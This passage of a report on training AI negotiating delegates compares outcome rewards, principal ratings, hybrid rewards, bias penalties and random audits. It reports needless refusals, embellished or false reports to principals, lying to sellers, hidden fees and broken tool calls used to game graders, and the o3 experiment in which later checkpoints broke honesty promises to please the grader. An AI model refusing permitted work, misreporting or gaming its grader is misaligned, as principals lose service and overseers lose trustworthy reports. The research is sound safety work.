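The weight on task utility also keeps a delegate from refusing everything. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models as delegates and found that three failed their principals in more than half of cases, mostly by refusing legitimate requests. For example, such a delegate might treat the principal's own notes as secret when asked to summarise them. None of the methods they tried, including reinforcement learning with a single reward, reduced both leaks and needless refusals. On the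 same test, Huang and colleagues' training cut needless refusals by Qwen3-4B from 41.7% to 11.1%, while leaks fell from 12.0% to 10.2%. The drop in leaks is small, but it shows that a delegate can refuse less without leaking more.

### Choosing the wrong outcome

Whether a deal closed is the easiest outcome to measure, but it is a poor guide to the deal's value. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 models through 1,800 price negotiations each in a simulator called TERMS-Bench. A program makes the counterparty's offers, following a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a bargaining stance, and a language model only puts the program's moves into words. Every tested model faces the same counterparties, so differences in the results come from the models.

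| Negotiator | Possible deals closed | Share of surplus captured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 |
| Program that keeps conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 |

Among the models that closed at least 97% of possible deals, their share of the surplus ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Doubao ranked first of the 13 models in deals closed but twelfth in surplus, while GLM-5.1 ranked twelfth in deals closed and second in surplus. The simple program in the last row gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. It matched Doubao's closing rate, so a developer who rewarded closed deals could train a delegate to concede.

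A reward for closing would be even worse when no good deal exists. In a third of the negotiations, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so the right choice was to walk away. Rewarding surplus avoids this problem because a deal beyond the principal's limit scores below zero.

Surplus shows that a delegate lost money but not why. All 13 models captured 0.009 to 0.063 less surplus when the counterparty's wording gave real clues to its stance than when it gave none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly wording led the models to concede too much. Training on surplus would penalise those concessions even if the developer never identified the cause.

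Rewarding measured outcomes would penalise leaks too, but only if the counterparty takes advantage of them. Liu wrote a careful rule-based delegate that captured 0.70 of the attainable surplus, then added one sentence that revealed its principal's limit. The scripted counterparty offered that limit and would not move, so the share fell to zero. Liu deliberately made this script harsher than today's AI counterparties, which often fail to use a limit they have been told. A delegate trained only against counterparties like these would have little reason to keep its principal's limit secret.

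A delegate may also learn lessons that hold only in the simulator. In TERMS-Bench, for example, which Zhang and colleagues built to test models, counterparties never walk away in the opening rounds. A delegate trained there could learn that an absurd first offer carries almost no risk, when a real laptop seller might stop replying.

### When the stated preferences are wrong

An outcome reward depends on the principal stating their preferences accurately, and errors in a limit have different effects from errors in a priority. If the laptop buyer would pay $550 but says $500, the delegate still has the right incentive to save each dollar, but it will turn down a $520 laptop that was worth buying. If the buyer says that an extra hour of battery life is worth $5 when it is worth $10, the formula gives the laptop with the better battery $55 and the cheaper one $60. Training then makes the delegate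 more consistently buy the cheaper laptop, even though the other suits the buyer better.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) measured how well people convey their preferences to an AI agent. They had 267 people in the United States make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then write instructions for an agent that would choose for them. Each person then made 13 new choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these from the earlier choices, and another predicted them from the written instructions. Bonus payments depended on the results, so people had a reason to write good instructions.

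The copy with the earlier choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71%. Just two earlier choices were as informative as the instructions. When an AI model wrote the instructions instead, the predictions were about as good as those from choices, which suggests that people struggled mainly to put their preferences into words. When asked whether they wanted an agent to use their earlier choices or their instructions, people picked the more accurate one no more often than chance.

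The gap of three percentage points matters less than the errors both methods made. Each mispredicted more than a quarter of the choices, where a coin toss would get half right. People are not perfectly consistent, so no method could have predicted every choice. Lotteries are also an artificial test, although they have only a few features, while a flat or a job has many more.

A developer could show a laptop buyer a few pairs of machines and infer from the buyer's choices how much they value battery life. These choices are opinions, like ratings, but the buyer makes them before the delegate has done anything, so the delegate can't influence them with a flattering report.

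### What a price leaves out

Even an accurate price can leave out much of what the principal cares about. Suppose the delegate falsely tells the seller that another laptop is available for $400, and the seller drops to $420. The lie doubles both the surplus and the reward. The principal may object to lying, or may have to deal with the seller again, but the formula includes neither concern. The delegate could also spend two days and 60 messages saving another $5 while the principal waits for a computer. Pan and colleagues found in their negotiations that payouts can also hide misconduct towards the principal.

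The developer can add these things to the formula. Each day's delay might cost $10, and a detected lie might cancel the reward. But someone has to think of each item in advance, give it a value and find a way to detect it.

### Learning to please the grader

A more basic problem is that a delegate may learn to satisfy whatever process scores it. Suppose the developer's program reads the price from the sales record. The delegate could agree to pay $420 for the laptop plus a separate $40 packing fee. The record would show $420 and the reward would double, but the principal would still pay $460. The separate fee would raise the delegate's reward without helping the principal, just as the embellished report raises its rating.

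A model can find such a trick by accident, without any concept of being scored. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether training also teaches models to act on their beliefs about the grader, the process that scores their work. This is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend.

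The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run for capabilities only, with no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

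| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favoured completion | Broke it when the grader favoured honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 other coding tests, the later versions also sided more with the grader on average, while their responses to disagreements between other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less. The size of the trend varied between tests. OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a finished product would break a promise.

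Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made the later version behave mostly honestly. A delegate like this might serve its principal well while it believed the grader would count packing fees, then add such fees once it believed the grader wouldn't. The same risk applies to approval ratings, since a principal who gives stars is also a grader. Switching to measured outcomes changes what such a delegate tries to satisfy, but doesn't make it care about the principal.

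### What satisfaction may capture

Satisfaction follows price only loosely. So far this has counted against ratings, but it could also mean that satisfaction reflects valuable things that the price leaves out. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, asked 103 students, members of the public and experienced negotiators what mattered to them in negotiations. Negotiation scholars sorted the answers, which fell into four groups: feelings about the terms, about oneself, about the process and about the relationship. Curhan and colleagues call these feelings subjective value and measure them with 16 questions.

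They then had 104 business students negotiate the sale of recycling equipment, with points for each term of the deal. Points correlated at 0.25 with feelings about the terms, but their correlation with the total score for subjective value was only 0.12, which was not statistically significant. By the end of the course, each student had negotiated with three classmates and rated each one as a possible teammate for a final exercise that counted towards their grade. Subjective value predicted these ratings better than points did. A rise of one standard deviation in subjective value went with a rise of 0.42 standard deviations in the rating, compared with 0.05 for points.

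In *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009) followed people who had negotiated job offers. Those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their jobs a year later, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had negotiated had no apparent effect on any of these outcomes. A developer who scored a delegate only on salary would therefore miss whatever made people more satisfied and more inclined to stay.

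But the study compares people's feelings with their later feelings, and a cheerful person might report high satisfaction both times. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) reports a two-round experiment that avoids part of this problem because its later measure was economic. Negotiators who felt better after the first round achieved better results in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterparts, even after controlling for the first round's economic results. Good feelings may have made people more cooperative or more persistent. Being likeable may also have helped some negotiators both enjoy the first round more and do better in the second.

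These studies are the best argument for keeping ratings, but the people in them negotiated for themselves. They knew whether the other side had listened to them and whether they had behaved well. A principal who delegates learns about the process mainly from the delegate's report, so the principal's rating may reflect a relationship that the delegate made up.

The case for ratings is also weaker for a laptop bought from a stranger than for a lease or a job, where the principal has to keep dealing with the counterparty. A tenant whose delegate saved $30 a month by threatening the landlord may find that repairs now take weeks. A rating collected after the first repair could reflect that delay, which a score based on the rent would miss.

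## Combining outcomes with ratings

A score based on the rent leaves out the landlord's goodwill, and a delegate can raise its rating by telling the principal a good story. Developers can combine the score and the rating in a hybrid reward, hoping that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Combining signals is not enough to prevent problems, since OpenAI's failed GPT-4o update also combined several. The result depends largely on how the developer combines the signals and which of them the delegate can influence.

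### The weighted sum

The simplest design adds the outcome score to the rating. Suppose the laptop delegate can either bargain hard, buy at the seller's limit of $380 and send a plain report, or settle early at $460 and send an embellished one. As a share of the whole range, the outcomes score 1.0 and 1/3. The principals can't tell how good either price is, so they rate the reports. The plain one gets three stars out of five, or 0.6, and the embellished one gets all five, or 1.0.

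If the outcome has weight w and the rating has weight 1 − w, the rewards are:

hard bargaining = w × 1.0 + (1 − w) × 0.6

early settlement = w × 1/3 + (1 − w) × 1.0

Hard bargaining leads by 2/3 on the outcome and trails by 0.4 on the rating, so it scores higher overall only if w × 2/3 > (1 − w) × 0.4, or w > 0.375.

This figure depends on how much the delegate can gain by bargaining. If hard bargaining only gets the price down to $440, which scores 0.5, the outcome weight has to exceed 0.71. A weight that is high enough when the savings are large can still favour embellishment when they are small.

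The incentive to embellish remains at any outcome weight below 1. At any such weight, a delegate that buys at $380 and falsely says the seller was tough gets a reward of 1.0, more than a delegate that gets the same price and reports it plainly.

### How much weight a rating deserves

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derived the condition under which an additional, imperfect signal of performance improves on a contract based on the payoff alone. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) state that the extra signal is worthless if and only if the payoff is a sufficient statistic for both payoff and signal, given the agent's action. Someone who knows the payoff would then learn nothing more from the signal about what the agent did. A rating of a laptop purchase therefore deserves no weight if principals base it purely on the price, but it deserves some if they also notice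 that the delegate ignored their request for a silver one.

That weight could be negative. If most five-star ratings for $460 purchases follow embellished reports, a high rating for a poor price is evidence of embellishment, and the developer should lower the reward.

In a simpler case, the price and the rating both measure the delegate's effort, with independent errors. The most precise average then weights each by the inverse of its error variance. If the rating's error variance is four times the price's, the price gets 80% of the weight and the rating 20%.

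*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* explains that Holmström's result assumes a risk-neutral principal and a risk-averse agent. Extra signals help because they make pay depend less on luck, and risk-averse agents want compensation for bearing that risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring the action of a risk-neutral agent. Standard training maximises average reward, much as a risk-neutral agent would, so this argument for extra signals doesn't carry over.

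A weaker argument for adding the rating is that it can reduce noise, which slows learning. In the example with weights of 80% and 20%, telling two behaviours apart would take a fifth fewer attempts with the rating added. But this assumes that the rating's errors are random, and those caused by embellishment are not.

In 1991, Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled an agent who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw attention away from the others, so a weak incentive or even a fixed wage may serve the principal better. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how his work moved from narrow models of performance pay to this broader view.

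By this logic, a delegate buying a laptop and rewarded only for price would spend its messages haggling and never ask about the battery. The model assumes that attention is scarce or takes effort. A trained delegate doesn't get tired, but it can send only so many messages before the seller loses patience. Its habits can also fade if the reward doesn't maintain them. The closest equivalent of a weak incentive is a small β, which preserves more of the starting model's habits, both good and bad.

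### What happens to the unrewarded task

In an experiment with coding and research agents, *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found the pattern that Holmström and Milgrom describe. Simulated users gave the agents deliberately vague requests. Each user had a preference about how the agent should behave, such as asking questions only at the beginning or writing in a particular format.

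The full reward was the sum of three parts: whether the agent succeeded at the task, how much effort the user needed to answer its questions, and how well it followed the user's preference. An agent gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer and lost 0.5 for each question that would require the user to do research. It gained another 0.05 for fully following the preference.

| Training | Coding score | Preferences followed, coding | Research score | Preferences followed, research |
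|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 64.8 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 48.2 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 76.9 |

Training on task success alone made the agents better at the task but worse at following preferences. The combined reward improved both, and task performance was almost as high as with task-only training. Leaving out only the preference reward reduced compliance with one formatting preference from nearly 100% to about 30%.

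Programs checked 6 of the 20 preferences, and a language model judged the other 14 against written criteria. Because the preference reward came from these checks rather than from an approval rating, the agent could not earn it just by making the user feel satisfied. A delegate's developer could do something similar by asking principals in advance how they want the delegate to behave, then checking the record against their answers.

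Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience use the coding agents. The average rating rose from 3.45 before training to 3.75 after, but the share of problems resolved rose only from 70% to 71%. GPT-5 resolved 85% but was rated only slightly higher than the trained agent, at 3.79. People may have had good reason to like an agent that asked useful questions, but their ratings would have been a poor guide to which agent solved more problems.

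### A minimum standard

A developer can ignore the rating unless the deal meets a standard, instead of adding the two scores. The table compares an equally weighted sum of the scores with a rule that awards the rating only if the price is $440 or less.

| Delegate's behaviour | Outcome | Rating | Weighted sum | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $380, plain report | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
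| $440, embellished report | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| $460, embellished report | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The $460 deal fails the standard, however flattering the delegate's report is. But among deals that meet the standard, only the rating counts, so the delegate does best by stopping at $440 and embellishing its report. The weighted sum ranked the $380 deal first. The developer could restore that ranking by using the weighted sum for deals that meet the standard and giving no reward for the rest.

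The level of the standard also matters. If it is $460, the early settlement qualifies and earns the full 1.0. If only 5% of attempts meet it, two thirds of groups of eight attempts will have none that qualify. All eight attempts in such a group get the same reward, so the delegate learns nothing from them.

A standard also has to cover more than price. In the negotiations Liu studied, 29% of the agreements that breached a duty still left the principal with a positive surplus, so a minimum price would have allowed them.

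In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested a softer version of this design on mathematics problems. A program marked each answer right or wrong, and a reward model then ranked the right answers and the wrong answers separately. Wrong answers scored between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a wrong answer could never score higher than a right one, however well presented it was.

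| Training reward | Easily checked problems | Harder-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Program only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Best weighted sum | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Separate bands for right and wrong | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| The same, with more weight on difficult problems | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best of three weighted sums was hardly better than the program alone. Keeping the groups apart helped much more, especially on problems whose answers a program has trouble recognising. The same researchers trained a model on hard-to-check problems using only the reward model. The trained model's reward rose from below 5 to above 30 in about 100 steps, while its accuracy on a standard test fell from about 75% to below 20%.

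These results may not carry over to delegates. The reward model was trained on answers with known correctness, which would not particularly teach it to favor flattering stories as people do. Most of the benefit also came from ranking the wrong answers against each other, which helped because some contained better reasoning than others. Ranking a delegate's failed deals by rating could instead reward the most misleading excuse.

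The narrow bands wouldn't necessarily prevent that. The experiment used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scales rewards by the group's standard deviation. If all eight attempts miss the standard, this scaling can make the tiny differences between their rewards count as much as large ones. The ratings alone would then determine what the delegate learned.

### A hybrid reward for a real negotiator

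Most of the negotiation research uses outcomes without ratings. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a seller's reward is its own utility from the final contract, and no other model judges its work. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter agent trained on economic results captured more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. Huang and colleagues' reward also penalised leaks, but it did not include the principal's opinion.

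Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, did use a hybrid reward, for a delegate that works for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform. It calls hotel managers and asks them to lower their room prices. A reward model trained on 6,632 preference examples supplies the main score, R. A language model judge and a set of rules supply a correction, E, which the formula limits to between −100 and 100:

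reward = R × (1 + E/100) if R is positive

reward = R × (1 − E/100) if R is negative

The checks can therefore reduce a score to zero or double it, but they can't change its sign. Under the published instructions, the judge deducts 20 points if the delegate accepts a price above the platform's limit. If those points enter the formula unchanged, they reduce a positive score by only a fifth. On the laptop's scale, the score for an embellished report on a deal beyond the principal's limit would fall from 1.0 to 0.8, which is still higher than the 0.6 for a plain report.

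In a live test with 9,653 conversations, 25.26% of price requests ended in agreement under the delegate trained on a hybrid reward, compared with 19.32% under the older system. This is the best evidence that such a delegate can do useful work. It doesn't show that the hybrid reward caused the improvement, because the older system was a different kind of program and the test didn't include a version trained on preferences alone. Zeng and colleagues also don't report how far the prices fell.

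One of their examples shows how preferences can add unsupported claims unnoticed. The delegate is told that it knows only the target price and the current price, and that it must not make things up. Yet in the preferred reply of a published training example, it tells a hotel that others nearby are lowering their prices, while in the rejected reply it simply repeats the offer. After training, the delegate told another hotel that several competitors had already cut their prices. The researchers present this reply as better than the reference answer. The published judging criteria don't cover whether such claims are true.

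The developers can add a criterion when they notice a problem, as they did after the delegate handled only one request in calls that involved several. This makes the reward easier to repair than a large set of ratings, but someone has to find each fault first.

These preferences came from annotators and experienced negotiators, not from principals rating finished deals. None of these experiments trained a negotiating delegate on both the measured value of its deals and its principal's ratings.

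### When some deals have no measured outcome

A developer may know what a hotel room should cost but not the lowest price the seller of a used laptop would have accepted. For models that work with images and text, *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) describes a way to handle both kinds of task, using a rule-based check where a task has a definite answer and a reward model everywhere else.

When the developer measures only some deals, the effect on a delegate depends on whether it can tell which ones. If it can't, the effective outcome weight is the original weight multiplied by the share of deals measured. In the laptop example, a weight of 0.7 is ample when the developer measures every deal. If the developer measures half of them and uses ratings alone for the rest, the effective weight is 0.35, and early settlement with an embellished report scores highest again. With the $440 standard,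 the developer must measure more than 40% of deals for hard bargaining to score higher than the early settlement.

If the delegate can tell which purchases have measured outcomes, it can learn to bargain hard over hotel rooms and embellish its reports on laptops. Raising the outcome weight for hotel rooms would then not help laptop buyers. Simulated outcomes, like those used for hindsight ratings, could replace some of the missing measurements if the simulation is sound.

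If training leaves out unmeasured deals, a delegate might instead learn to add fees or extras that make a poor deal impossible to score, much as Cursor's coding model learned to avoid being scored by making broken tool calls.

### Penalising a known bias

When a developer knows which mistake raters tend to make, it can subtract a penalty for exploiting it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction for sycophancy. The corrected reward is

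r − λ × A

where A is 1 if the response agrees with a false belief expressed by the user, and 0 otherwise. The penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so a delegate can still agree with a principal who is right.

Their Theorem 6 gives the size of the penalty for each prompt:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting responses. If correction already has the advantage, the penalty is zero.

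The same formula works for other behaviours that a developer can label, such as embellishment. In the earlier example, embellished reports earned 1.0 and plain ones 0.5. The penalty is then 0.5 at any β, which gives both kinds the same reward and keeps embellishment at its starting rate of 20%. If rewards vary within each group, the penalty can depend on β, so a developer who trains harder has to recalculate it.

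The theorem guarantees that training won't make the behaviour more common than it was in the starting model. Of all the models that meet this condition, the corrected reward gives the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, which preserves as much as possible of what the model learned from the ratings. But it doesn't remove sycophancy that was already there, so a delegate that embellished a fifth of its reports before training would still do so afterwards.

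The developer also has to detect the behaviour. For sycophancy, this means knowing which of the principal's beliefs are false and whether the response endorses them. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model judge, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity. They warn that endorsement is often implicit and that a model may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

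Even a fairly good detector may not be enough. Suppose it initially misses one embellished report in five, and the developer applies the 0.5 penalty to those it catches. At β = 4, embellishment rises from 20% to 36% of reports, compared with 65% without a penalty, and the detector then misses almost two thirds of the embellished reports. The detected rate falls from 16% to 13% of all reports, so the training appears to have reduced embellishment.

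Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so the paper derives a single penalty that holds the average rate of agreement steady. Agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others. Other researchers had earlier found that subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their minimal version preserves more of RLHF's benefits.

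### Random audits

A developer can't check every report but can check a random sample. For the laptop, an auditor would compare the delegate's account with its messages to the seller, and the price with recent sales or with what another delegate achieved. The developer should draw the sample after the deals are finished, so that the delegate can't tell which deals will be checked and act honestly only in those.

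Developers can use audits as a warning or as part of the reward. As a warning, audits show whether highly rated deals are still better and whether false reports are becoming more common. If the share of false reports rose from 20% to 30% between two versions, auditing 300 deals from each would detect the increase about four times in five. Few developers of a widely used delegate would find that expensive.

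Using audits as a deterrent is harder. In the laptop example, embellishing a report raises its rating by 0.4. If the developer audits 5% of deals and catches every false report it audits, the penalty has to exceed 8 to outweigh the gain. If the auditors catch only half, it has to exceed 16. Some training methods don't allow such large penalties. Sun and colleagues, for example, limit the total reward to between 0 and 1, so an audit can take away no more than the whole reward. The developer would then need to audit over 40% of deals.

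Unlike a worker, who may behave well after merely hearing about the audits, a model learns mainly from the penalties applied in training. The o3 experiment described earlier suggests that some models also respond to their beliefs about the grader, which would give them an incentive to predict when they won't be audited.

Audits that feed into the reward become another target. The developer therefore needs a separate set of checks that it never uses in training.

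### Loyalty tests as audits

Tests written by outsiders could provide such checks. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) describes one commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative. The test gives an agent a written contract setting out its duties, along with the user's spending limits and preferences, then presents 47 situations. In one, the agent must recommend a television while a shop offers it a commission.

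The published run used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. A language model judge passed it in 33 of the 40 consumer situations and all 7 business ones. In each of the seven failures, the agent refused to do something it was allowed to do. In one, it declined to estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic because its instructions covered purchases from approved vendors. A principal would soon notice such a refusal, but a developer that trained heavily on penalties for disloyalty might not anticipate it.

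Some of the passes are weak evidence of loyalty. The agent passed all 47 checks for letting the user confirm a transaction, including some where it had refused the request and there was nothing to confirm. The check can rely on phrases such as "Would you like me to proceed?", which a delegate could easily learn to add. Only three situations provided the signals needed to check whether a commission had influenced the agent. Greenwood marks the others as not applicable, but an earlier version of the test counted at least one of them as a pass.

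The test evaluates a delegate's conduct in single replies rather than long negotiations. It could show that the delegate discloses commissions but not that it got a good price, and it has no record of bargaining for checking the story about the tough laptop seller. Greenwood also notes that the test doesn't examine whether incentives from training might override the contract.

Liu's benchmark does have such a record. One of its checks detects delegates that ask their principal to approve an amount the counterparty hasn't offered. Models did this in 0% to 27% of negotiations, though only one of the 17 exceeded 7%. A principal who saw only the request could give the delegate a good rating, but an auditor with the log can find the misstatement by comparing the requested amount with the counterparty's offer.
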